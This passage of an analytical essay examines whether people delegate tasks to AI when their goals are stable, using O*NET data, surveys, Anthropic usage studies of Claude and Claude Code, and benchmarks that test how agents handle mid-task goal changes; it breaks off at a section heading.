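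The task a worker is doing explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether they use AI for it. The task and the worker's identity together explain 44 percent. An average rating of how often each task's goal changes could explain at most that 11 percent, because the identity of the task already captures all of its average properties.

Goal stability could still matter more than this suggests. Two designers may do the same task, one for a couple who know what they want and one for a couple who don't. In the survey, any effect of that difference would look like a difference between the designers. To detect the effect, researchers would have to ask workers about their own clients and managers.

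Experience with AI also makes it hard to tell which tasks came first. Bick and colleagues estimate that when the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI rises by 10 percentage points, the chance that the worker uses AI for a given task rises by 5 to 7 points. To reduce the influence of personal enthusiasm, they predicted each worker's use from what other people did with the same tasks. An analyst might first use AI to clean data, where the goal is fixed, and three months later use it for marketing plans too. A survey of current use only would record both tasks but not their order.

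### Testing the hypothesis with O*NET

A direct test would ask many workers about several of their tasks and estimate this equation:

Aᵢₜ = β₁Rₜ + β₂Fₜ + β₃Cₜ + β₄Eₜ + β₅Sₜ + β₆Dₜ + uᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here Aᵢₜ is 1 if worker i lets AI do all or nearly all of task t, and 0 otherwise. The term uᵢ is the worker's general inclination to use AI, so the equation compares tasks within each worker's job. The last term, εᵢₜ, covers everything else.

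| Term | What it measures | What its coefficient would mean |
|---|---|---|
| R | How often principals revised the goal before AI could do the task | Negative if people hand over stable tasks first, positive if AI appeals most to people who are still deciding |
| F | How far explicit rules determine the work | Positive if people hand over routine work first, whoever sets the goal |
| C | Ease of checking | Positive if people hand over what they can check |
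| E | What AI can do, from an exposure score | Positive if people use AI where it works |
| S | The cost of a mistake | Negative if people keep risky tasks for themselves |
| D | How long the task takes | Negative if long tasks defeat AI, positive if the time saved matters more |

If R counts revisions and β₁ is −0.04, one more revision is associated with a four-percentage-point lower chance of delegation among tasks that are otherwise alike. Estimating the equation with and without C would help. If β₁ is clearly negative without C and close to zero with it, stability may have been a proxy for ease of checking. But if unsettled goals make some work hard to check, the coefficient on C absorbs part of R's effect.

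O*NET has no measure of R, and the nearest thing is its item on workers' freedom to set their own tasks, priorities and goals. O*NET also asks workers, "How automated is the job?" According to Singulariki's *Degree of Automation*, a page on a site that presents O*NET data, the average across 894 occupations is 2.08 out of 5. A researcher could therefore estimate a cruder equation today, with one observation per occupation:

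Automation = b₀ + b₁(freedom to set goals) + b₂(repetition) + b₃(exactness) + b₄(AI exposure) + e

A negative b₁ would mean that jobs in which workers set more of their own goals are less automated than otherwise similar jobs. The other coefficients would show whether repetitive, exacting or AI-exposed jobs are more automated when the remaining measures are equal, and b₀ is the intercept. No published study appears to report this regression, or even the simple correlation between the two O*NET items.

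The result would be hard to interpret anyway because the item, like the problem-solving rating in the study of multinational firms, measures what a worker decides, not whether the principal's wishes change. A designer with little freedom can still have a client who changes their mind every week. Causation could also run the other way, since a machine that sets the pace of work leaves its operator less to decide. And the automation item covers every kind of machine, so it would mostly reflect decisions that employers made before generative AI existed.

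Other O*NET ratings don't solve the problem. O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* lists "Developing Objectives and Strategies", which covers establishing long-range objectives but, again, not revising them. Singulariki's *Freedom to Make Decisions* gives an average of 4.09 out of 5 for the item in its title. Adding that item to the equation could help separate setting goals from general independence, although the two probably overlap so much that the estimates would be imprecise.

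It would be better to add a question about how often the person who wants the work changes what they want before accepting it. According to O*NET's *Data Dictionary 30.3* (2026), workers already rate how often they do each task on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", and the department could use a similar scale. A cheaper option would be to rate goal revision by combining AI and expert judgment, as O*NET now does for the personal qualities that suit each occupation. But a language model would have to guess from a one-line description how clients behave.

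### Can a list of tasks describe a job?

Tests like these assume that someone can break a job into tasks. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares O*NET to the failed attempts to program computers to recognise a cat by writing down the steps. In his view, most jobs consist of interconnected activities that nobody can fully describe. He found that O*NET makes administering a family trust look comparable to running a desk at a quantitative hedge fund.

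Evans also asks whether a list of tasks would have predicted earlier changes. After a century of machines that automated accounting, there were more accountants. The internet left a good journalist's work largely unchanged but destroyed the local advertising monopolies that paid for it. Someone who looked at a taxi driver's tasks in 2005 would not have foreseen Uber.

These cases are stronger evidence against forecasts of employment than against a hypothesis about delegation. In the late 1970s, accountants used the spreadsheet program VisiCalc to do month-long projects in a few days. They handed over the recalculation, which has a stable goal, and then found other things to do. The hypothesis predicts what accountants will hand over, not how many accountants there will be.

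Evans responds to the objection that exposure scores are right on average by saying that nobody knows whether the exceptions are bigger than the rule. The survey by Bick and colleagues partly answers this. The best scores account for about half the variation in AI use between occupations, so task lists are informative. But the survey also supports Evans, because workers said they did an average of only 4.7 of the ten activities they were shown, which O*NET rates as most important to their occupation.

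The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* defends AI exposure scores as a research tool, but warns that they depend on how researchers divide jobs into tasks, and sometimes on whether a chatbot can judge its own abilities. Dividing jobs into tasks is a particular problem for studying goal stability because task statements leave out the principal. "Prepare research reports" reads the same whether the report is for a regulator with a fixed template or a committee that can't agree on what it wants to know.

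Another objection is that tasks in a job depend on each other. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue this in *Messy Jobs*, which the journalist Peter Coy summarises in *May Your Job Be Messy*. One person often does very different tasks because splitting them up would require constant coordination. Garicano illustrates this with an imaginary historian who studies only May 13, 1775, and has to consult the specialists on May 12 and May 14 about everything. Radiologists, for example, read scans but also talk to patients, advise surgeons and sign the diagnosis. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but they are now among the best-paid and hardest-to-hire specialists in medicine.

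Garicano, Li and Wu propose an "autonomy threshold" below which AI assists a person and above which it takes over. The threshold is higher for messier work. Single, clean tasks with verifiable results, such as writing a function for a well-specified program, cross it first. Their prediction is close to the latitude version of the hypothesis, but it is based on clear specifications and ease of checking, and doesn't include whether the goal will change as a separate factor.

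Their receptionist example shows why that role should be considered separately. Every visitor wants something different, which makes the job messy, but Coy reports Garicano's view that a kiosk could still replace the receptionist because the work isn't intellectually demanding. Another possible explanation is that, although visitors differ from each other, each one probably wants the same thing throughout their two minutes at the desk. The survey can't settle which explanation is right. Only 8 percent of receptionists use generative AI, but the survey covers only people with jobs, so it leaves out any receptionist whom a kiosk has already replaced.

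Bundling may also help explain why a worker's occupation predicts AI use for a task slightly better than the task itself does, although learning that carries over from one task to another could have the same effect. The equation with uᵢ addresses part of this problem by comparing a radiologist's scans with the same radiologist's conversations. If the hypothesis is right, the scans should be delegated to AI before the conversations, even if radiologists keep their jobs.

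The equation leaves out changes that spread from one task to another. A rater who saw only the kitchen designer's list of cabinets would probably call its goal stable, and miss that the list depends on where the couple want the sink. AI makes it easier to separate the two tasks, but whoever separates them has to make sure the system handling the list is given the sink's location. A survey of goal revision should therefore ask how often workers redo a task because something changed elsewhere in the job.

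## What do people hand to AI, and what do they keep?

Task databases can't show whether a client tends to change their mind, so this section looks at delegation itself. Researchers have asked people what they would hand to an AI, and Anthropic has published several studies of what people hand to Claude. The survey answers are about imagined systems, while the usage records cover real work but leave out everything people decided to do themselves.

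### What people say they would hand over

In 2019 Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan proposed that four factors determine which tasks people will give to AI: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Whether a person's goal might change isn't one of them, but it could affect risk and trust. For example, a client who might still go to court takes a bigger risk by letting an AI sign a settlement, and has less reason to trust it to do so.

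*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) discusses this framework along with a much larger 2025 survey by Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford. Shao's team asked 1,500 American workers how much AI involvement they wanted in 844 tasks from 104 occupations, and asked AI experts how much human involvement each task needed. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary.

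The experts' ratings roughly account for what AI can do, so that gap comes from something other than difficulty. People may want to stay involved because they expect their boss or client to change course, but they might also enjoy the work or fear for their job. Neither result measures how often goals change.

Wheeler and colleagues ran their own survey between April and July 2026, with 289 American adults who had all used AI before. Each person considered nine activities, one from each of nine areas of life, picked at random from 45 scenarios such as booking travel, keeping a journal and screening job applicants. For the main question, participants had to suppose that an AI could do the whole task, then say how much of it they would want the AI to do. Testing the hypothesis requires removing differences in difficulty between tasks, and this wording removes much of that difference.

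People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 percent of answers and none of it in 16 percent. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37, creative work 1.93 and mental health 1.51. This ranking only partly matches how stable people's goals are. Someone who wants a dentist's appointment usually goes on wanting it, while a writer may find out halfway through what a story is about. But travel, at the top, includes finding restaurants and hotels, where people often change their minds, and the workplace group, in the lower half, includes claiming back expenses, which has a settled goal. Fewer than 60 people on average rated each scenario, so the survey can't reliably compare individual activities.

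Trust was the strongest predictor. For each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, people wanted about half a point more automation. They also wanted more if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Each scenario came with up to 22 questions, but none asked whether the person might want something different before the task was finished. People who expected to change their minds might have reported low trust instead, so the trust result might include part of the effect of an unsettled goal.

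Wheeler and colleagues conclude that a single scale of automation is too crude, so they separate four aspects of delegation: execution (how much of the work the AI does), collaboration (how involved the person stays), leadership (how far the AI directs the work) and authority (whether a person has to approve important actions). One participant would delegate nearly all of the execution but none of the authority, wanting an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

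An unsettled goal should matter most for authority. If you approve the appointment last, you can change your mind until the moment of booking, and all you lose is the AI's search. But a person with a perfectly settled goal might ask for the same arrangement because they expect the AI to make mistakes. And the wish may be less common than the paper's emphasis on "bounded autonomy" suggests. Of 2,156 usable descriptions of how the AI should do the task, 48 percent asked it to act or produce the result itself, and 66 percent asked for help or suggestions, with some asking for both. Only 8.8 percent explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. (Many people may have taken that right for granted.)

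In a survey Anthropic launched in April 2026, users who named tasks that AI would never be able to do most often explained that AI lacks judgment, awareness of context and the ability to reason about a situation. Some, especially those with at least 15 years' work experience, also mentioned building trust and managing people. Either answer could include knowing when a client is about to change their mind, but the published results are too general to tell.

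### Conversations and programs

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Claude reads a sample of conversations and sorts each into one of five modes, two of which count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user hands over the task and then comments on the result. The other three modes, which count as augmentation, are learning about something, working on a task together with Claude, and asking Claude to check the user's own work.

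| Date of the data | Automated chats | Augmented chats | Automated use through software |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not yet studied |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | Still the larger share |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Sharply lower than in November |

The August figures come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), and the November chat figures from Anthropic (2026). The 44 percent for February comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the March report. The latest edition, from June 2026, analyses different types of output and gives no overall share.

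August is the only month in which automation exceeded augmentation in chats. The size of the later drop in automation depends partly on which model classified the conversations. When Appel and colleagues classified the same August conversations with an older version of Claude, they got 45 percent automation instead of 49, a difference as large as the drop between August and November.

Neither automation nor augmentation corresponds to a stable goal. One of Anthropic's examples of automation is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If the user realised the email was too stiff only after reading the draft, the goal changed during the task. Someone who asks Claude to explain photosynthesis wants the same thing from start to finish, yet that conversation counts as augmentation.

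Businesses' use of Claude through their own software is better suited to testing the hypothesis. Their programs send requests to Claude through an API. Suppose a firm writes a program that sends each incoming invoice to Claude with an instruction to extract the amount and the due date. Someone has to settle on that instruction before the first invoice arrives, and changing it means editing the program. Nobody reconsiders the instruction while the program runs, so the program is a sign that the firm expected to want the same thing for a while.

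By that reasoning, the 77 percent for August supports the hypothesis, since only about half of chats were automated. But the interface produces part of the difference. A program that forwards invoices can't discuss them with Claude, so nearly any task a firm puts into such a program will count as automated, whatever the firm's reason for choosing it.

The choice of tasks is more informative. In November 2025, office and administrative work made up 13 percent of API use, up three percentage points since August. Anthropic's examples include email management, document processing and scheduling. Most of these tasks have settled goals, but they are also routine, as Anthropic notes. Appel and colleagues suggest that firms automate some tasks before others partly because complex work requires information that firms haven't yet collected in a form Claude can use. That is a problem of specification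 cost, and a firm could have it even if its goal hadn't changed in ten years.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides better evidence for the latitude version of the hypothesis. The researchers had Claude rate how independently AI agents were working in nearly a million actions on the API, and grouped similar actions. The groups with the highest ratings included monitoring the health of computer systems, sending meeting reminders, and watching an inbox for urgent business messages. These are standing orders, and a person who wants to hear about urgent messages today will almost certainly want to hear about them next week. But a missed reminder is also a small loss, and Claude rated all three groups as low-risk, so low stakes could explain the latitude just as well. These groups are also only a handful of published examples from a much longer list.

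API use is a poor sign of a stable goal when a company builds a chat assistant on the API and passes along whatever its customers want. The same is true of coding tools, which probably affects the February figures. According to Anthropic (2026), its coding agent Claude Code accounted for a large share of the API traffic in the sample by then, and the agent splits one piece of work into many small requests. The marketing news site PPC Land attributes the sharp fall in automation to a shift in how workflows are classified. The fall does not show that businesses stopped delegating invoice processing to AI.

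Firms may also settle their goals so that they can automate, as Ford may have done. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Counting a firm's edits to a program's instructions would show roughly how often its goals changed, but the count would cover only the period after the reorganisation. It would also include edits people made because the first wording didn't work.

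Experienced chat users don't hand over more whole tasks than newer users. In the February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer directive instructions and more often worked through a task together with Claude. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that automated use might be typical of experienced users, and it treats this result as evidence against that. Experienced users' conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed than otherwise similar conversations by newer users. They may have collaborated more because they had learned to bring Claude work whose goal they hadn't settled yet. But they also brought harder tasks, which need more discussion even when the goal doesn't change.

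### Who decides what in a coding session?

Claude Code can read files, edit programs and run commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

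On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. This split resembles the one between client and lawyer in the Minnesota rule, and Simon's model would predict it for a worker with no objections.

The division is good evidence that people keep most of the goal-setting, but weaker evidence about why. Users would have to make many of the planning decisions even if they never changed their minds, because someone has to tell Claude what to build. A better test would compare sessions to see whether users who revised their requirements more often also kept more of the planning decisions. That result would support the latitude version of the hypothesis more strongly, but Anthropic hasn't published the comparison.

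Claude also made the other 30 percent of planning decisions. When it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions, such as reading a file or running a test, for each instruction from the user. When the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, it took about eight. So Claude worked longest between instructions when the user had said least about the goal. Some of those users may have been happy with any reasonable result, and others may have been waiting to see what Claude produced before deciding what they wanted.

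Some people bring unsettled goals to the tool. About 14 percent of sessions were spent exploring an existing system or planning a change before making it, and the model detected no clear goal in roughly 8 percent. These sessions count against the strictest form of the hypothesis, in which people keep a task to themselves until they know what they want. They fit the latitude version if people watch them more closely than other sessions, but again there is no published comparison.

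Expert users got more work out of each instruction. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. A novice's instruction typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. The pattern held for every kind of work. The difference was smaller after the researchers accounted for the value of the task, the user's occupation and the model, but each step up the five-point expertise scale still went with 9 percent more actions.

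If experts know what they want, this is the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles the accounts. The accountant's goal is stable and also easy to specify. The rating can't distinguish stable goals from easily specified ones, because Claude based it partly on how precisely the user gave directions. Someone can give precise instructions and later want something else, as in the trust dispute.

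The researchers could check some of these labels independently. Claude Code automatically records whether a session changed any code, and more than 90 percent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code had done so. No automatic record exists of who made a decision or whether a user changed their mind, so those labels depend entirely on a model reading the transcript and judging how much of the credit belongs to Claude. The study also excludes sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. Those sessions probably have the most settled goals, so excluding them may leave out some of the best evidence for the hypothesis.

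### Why people interrupt

The autonomy study includes the only direct count of people changing their requirements while an AI agent was working. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts. New users of Claude Code interrupted in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. Claude grouped the common reasons from a sample of 500,000 interruptions.

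| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions | Did the goal change? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Usually not, though some corrections may be second thoughts |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | No |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | Probably not |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | No |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% | Probably |

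If the mix of reasons was the same for all users, people interrupted between 0.25 percent of turns (5 percent of 5 percent) and 0.45 percent (5 percent of 9 percent) because their requirements had changed. Some of those requirements may have changed because circumstances did, such as when a user's employer introduced a new rule, so the share of turns that people interrupted because they wanted something different could be lower.

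The share of interruptions caused by changed requirements could also be higher. When a user stops Claude and writes that the button should be on the left, the transcript may not show whether they wanted it there all along. If a third of the "context or corrections" were really changes of mind, changed requirements would account for about 16 percent of interruptions and at most 1.4 percent of turns. Even with that much mislabelling, people would rarely be stopping Claude in the middle of a turn to ask for something new.

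Selection is one possible explanation. If people start Claude only after they have decided what they want, tasks with unsettled goals never enter the data. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, half have a 1 percent chance of a changed goal and half have a 10 percent chance. If people delegate all of the stable tasks and a fifth of the others, the goal would change in an average of 15 of the 600 delegated tasks, or 2.5 percent, compared with 5.5 percent of all 1,000. The hypothesis therefore predicts a low rate of change among delegated tasks.

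But the rate would also be low if goals in software rarely changed within a few minutes, whoever was doing the work. To detect selection, researchers need to know how often goals change in similar work that people kept (the 5.5 percent) as well as in the work they delegated (the 2.5 percent), and Anthropic has no record of the work people kept.

The turns were also very short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. A client who keeps changing their mind about a kitchen over three months might easily not change it in any given 45 seconds. People are more likely to revise a goal when they see a result, which is usually after the turn has ended. In the decision study, a typical session had about four turns. A user who looked at the first version of a web page and asked for a completely different one would have changed the goal without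 interrupting a turn.

Users can also change their goals when Claude pauses to ask them something. Claude did this often, and 35 percent of the time it paused to offer a choice between approaches. A user who sees the options may realise they want none of them. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Interruption counts don't include any changes of mind that these questions prompted.

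The interruption rate may also miss more changes of mind among new users. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users let it proceed without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. A user who approves each step can reject one and ask for something else, which may not count as an interruption, whereas a user who has switched approval off has to interrupt. Part of the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent might therefore come from users who change their minds as often as before but now interrupt instead of rejecting a step, though Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs redirecting.

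Users can interrupt an agent only if they are watching it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week. A person can therefore change their mind in a meeting while an agent carries on with the old goal, in which case the record shows no interruption and the agent has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

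People seem to keep some control over the steps that are hardest to undo. In the API sample, 73 percent of agents' actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the earlier calculation, this means that L (the loss from work on a stale goal) is small for most of what people delegate, so delegation could be worthwhile even for principals who change their minds fairly often. But people were involved less often in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, than in the simplest ones (67 percent of actions compared with 87 percent). Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower.

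Software accounted for nearly half of the API actions and almost all of the Claude Code sessions. Developers can usually run a program to see whether it works and, unlike a client who has signed a settlement, can go back to an earlier version if they change their minds. Lawyers or designers who use agents could be quite different from developers in how often their requirements change and how willing they are to let an agent continue unwatched.

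### Open goals and unstable goals

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index seems to contain the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. Anthropic had a model rate how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Calculations, translations and simple questions got the lowest ratings, while apps, websites, games and presentations got the highest. If people gave AI the most latitude when their goals were most settled, translation should have been near the top.

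These ratings mostly reflect how open the goal is, meaning how many different results would satisfy the principal. A goal is unstable if the principal's idea of a satisfactory result changes along the way. An open goal can still be stable, as when someone asks for a simple game for a child's birthday and would be happy with many different games from the day they ask until the party.

| | The goal will probably stay the same | The goal may well change |
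|---|---|---|
| Few results would do | Translating a birth certificate | Ordering one particular sofa for a buyer who is still wavering |
| Many results would do | Making a simple game for a party | Redesigning a kitchen |

To put it more exactly, let A be the set of results the principal would accept when handing over the task, and B the set they would accept at the end. The goal is open when A is large, and unstable when B differs from A. If the agent is equally likely to produce any result in A, the chance that the principal will still want it is

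|A ∩ B| / |A|,

the share of the original set that is still acceptable. Suppose a baker would be happy with any of 200 website designs and later decides against the 40 with dark backgrounds. The agent's design has an 80 percent chance of surviving. If someone orders a Spanish translation and then decides to publish in Portuguese instead, the chance is zero. An open goal can therefore make a change of mind less costly, which gives people a reason to delegate open tasks even when they aren't sure what they want.

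The protection disappears when the principal no longer wants something that all the acceptable results had in common. If every layout the couple would have accepted had an island, deciding on a table instead rules them all out. Open goals may also change more often, because people who start with a vague idea tend to form a preference when they see the first version. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task, and the Index measures neither.

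A low rating for translation doesn't show reluctance to delegate it, either. Someone who pastes in a contract and sends off the Spanish version without reading it has delegated the entire task, but the rating is low because the text left Claude little to decide. Comparing the same output under different conditions helps show how willing people are to delegate.

The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat products, including Anthropic's longer-task agent Cowork, involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt from a person. Anthropic says the requests were similar in both places. It also finds that Claude Code users left more to Claude's judgment for 26 of 31 types of output. About two thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came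 from a different mix of outputs.

The choice of model explains only some of the difference in latitude between Claude Code and chat. Claude Code sessions used Opus, the most capable class of model in the comparison, far more often than chats did, but a gap remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with the mid-range Sonnet models. If writers' goals are equally unsettled in both products, then the product strongly affects latitude and the hypothesis leaves out an important factor. For example, a coding agent can read notes and earlier posts from the user's files, so the user may have less to explain.

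Writers who already know what the post should say may also be choosing Claude Code and giving it one instruction, while those still working out their argument stay in the chat. Their opening requests could look alike, because the difference is in what they would ask for next. A writer could also use 13 rounds without changing their mind, by going through a finished outline one section at a time or correcting the same clumsy sentence over and over.

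Anthropic could probably find out by having its model label each later message as a correction, the next step in the original plan, or a new goal. People, ideally the users themselves, would need to check a sample of the labels, since only the users know what they wanted at the start. If people writing in chat had replaced their original goal much more often than those using Claude Code, the 13 rounds would support the hypothesis. If both groups had changed it equally often, the blog posts would be a case of people giving an agent more latitude without having settled on what they wanted.

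## How well do AI agents cope when the goal changes midway?

If AI agents adapted to a change of goal as well as human assistants do, an unsettled goal would be no reason to keep a task from them. How well they adapt affects how much work they waste on an outdated goal, and that waste was the main limit on delegation to a prompted AI in the earlier calculation.

Suppose the couple redesigning their kitchen decide against an island while an agent is working on the plans. The agent might not notice and order the island anyway. It might notice and draw a table instead, but keep the water pipe it had planned for the island's sink. Or, if the couple said only that they no longer wanted the island, it might guess that they wanted a breakfast bar and order one without asking. Each failure needs a different remedy, but the result alone often doesn't show which one occurred.

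In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers built benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in which the goal changes partway through. Their main results compare agents with other agents, or with the same agent when the goal stays the same. These comparisons can show that changing the goal makes agents perform worse, but not whether it affects agents more than it affects people.

### When the user announces the change

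Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux from tasks that already had graders, such as maths problems and short programs. They split each task into separate requirements. A language model playing the user then adds, replaces and withdraws requests until what remains matches the original task, so the original grader still works.

Here is an invented example, based on the problem of what 60 floor tiles cost at $4 each.

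| What the user does | Type of edit | Correct total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the cost of 60 tiles at $5 each | Starting goal | $300 |
| Asks for 10 spare tiles as well | Add | $350 |
| Switches to the $4 tiles | Replace | $280 |
| Drops the spares | Delete | $240 |

The user then asks for the final answer without repeating what they now want. An answer of $280 means the agent kept the spares, and $300 means it kept the old price. Zhang and colleagues call a value the user later replaces a "variant", and a request the user later withdraws a "decoy". They keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade.

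Eight models were tested on 125 tasks, first with the final goal stated in a single message and then in conversations with more and more variants and decoys. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model got completely right.

| Model | Final goal stated directly | Few changes | More changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59 | 34 | 24 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58 | 37 | 38 | 20 |
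| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 38 | 32 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 58 | 37 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 38 | 26 | 22 |
| HY3 | 59 | 33 | 30 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64 | 45 | 31 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59 | 29 | 24 | 23 |

The scores for directly stated goals look low because 42 of the tasks ask for summaries or descriptions of data, where full marks are very hard to get. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got them. On the other 83 tasks, it was right 79 times when given the final goal directly and 33 times after the conversations with the most changes.

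Those conversations were also long, which could lower a model's score even if the goal stayed the same. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the whole goal at the start and had the user keep confirming that nothing had changed. Its average score was 0.78 with a single message, 0.73 in the long conversation without changes, and 0.47 in an equally long one where the goal changed. So length explains little of the overall loss. The exception was maths, where the model scored 0.67 whether or not the goal changed, though there were only 21 problems.

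Agents sometimes failed by following old instructions, but in the transcripts they often correctly left out a request that the user had withdrawn. When the task involved calling a software function, a common mistake was putting the new value in the wrong place.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a fix called StateForge. After every message, a second model updates a list of what the user currently wants and strikes out any conclusions that depended on abandoned requests (such as the pipe for the island's sink). The agent sees this list just before the newest message. With StateForge, Qwen3.5-122B's average score rose from 0.37 to 0.47. (The 0.47 in the length test came from a different run, so it isn't comparable with these scores.) But in a direct comparison, a simple recap that used as much computation did about as well as StateForge.

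When the researchers gave the agent an exact list of the final requirements, its score reached 0.55, still far below the 0.78 for a single message. The agent had the right goal but did worse because it also had the rest of the conversation. This looks like the failure in which an agent notices the change but keeps parts of the old goal.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found that some models' scores fell much less in software work. Over six changes to the goal, GPT-5.5 fell from 99 to 80.5 percent on school maths problems, but only from 86 to 80 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs. The drop on SWE-Bench Verified amounts to three bugs in a sample of 50. On the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86 to 84 percent, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76. Three other models fell to zero, and Tack and colleagues report that several agents,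 including GPT-5.1, used up their allowed tool calls.

However, only two of the six changes were revisions. In two others, the user supplied a detail they had left out, and in the last two, they moved on to a related task. The losses therefore include the effects of incomplete instructions.

Newer models still have trouble when the goal changes during a web task. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 181 tasks such as finding a flight. The researchers sent each revision when the agent reached a set stage, such as seeing the search results, so that fast and slow agents received it at the same point in the task. The models adjusted their behaviour promptly after 67 to 69 percent of revisions and completed 28 to 43 percent of tasks in full.

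The low completion rates don't show how much the revisions hurt performance, because agents might have failed many of these tasks anyway. DynaRev reports mixed effects from sending requirements midway. In 76 of the tasks, the user only adds requirements, such as avoiding overnight flights. A real traveller might have wanted that from the start and forgotten to mention it.

### When the user says nothing

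A principal may also change their mind without telling the agent. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) study this in *Beyond Oracle Communication* with Drift-Bench++, a benchmark set in an online shop, a retail service desk and an airline. The simulated customer's first message already contains a mistake or omission. The customer may then switch goals without saying so and answer any later questions according to the new goal. A human assistant would also have to ask to learn of the switch, so the benchmark largely tests whether agents ask.

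The standard customer starts with ten points of patience and loses two for each question the agent asks and four for each proposal they reject. When the points run out, the agent has to submit its best attempt.

The researchers divide successes into two kinds. A success is "Earned" if the agent had found out every hidden requirement of the customer's final goal before it committed to an answer, and "Inferred" if at least one was still unknown to it. They compared results with and without goal changes. The figures below are for retail, using the most elaborate method they tried, in which the agent keeps notes on what the customer wants, checks proposals against those notes, and learns from earlier customers which questions are useful.

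| | Goal never changes | Goal may change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 86% | 71% |
| Earned | 69% | 37% |
| Inferred | 13% | 31% |

(Earned and Inferred don't add up to overall success because they leave out conversations in which nothing was hidden at the end.)

Overall success fell by 15 points, but Earned success fell by almost half. Among successes where something was hidden from the agent, the share in which it had to guess rose from 15 to 46 percent. Guessing can be reasonable because many customers want similar things, but the next customer might want something less typical. A principal who looked only at the success rate would overestimate how well the agent understood them.

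Agents that could ask questions coped better. In retail, introducing goal changes lowered success by 24 points for an agent that couldn't ask anything, 19 for one that simply asked when unsure, and 15 for the elaborate method. The losses were smaller in the other two settings, but the order was the same.

When the elaborate method failed in retail after a change that altered the correct answer, 74 percent of its final submissions would have satisfied the customer's old goal, compared with 42 percent for the airline and 8 percent for the online shop. Some of the retail agents may have been right when they acted, because the customer could change their mind after the agent had already altered an order.

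The retail scoring is also lenient about such cases. The agent must complete the customer's current request, but it doesn't have to leave the shop's database in exactly the right state, because some earlier actions can't be undone. An agent could therefore carry out a request the customer had dropped, then carry out the new one, and still count as successful.

### Measuring how fast an agent recovers

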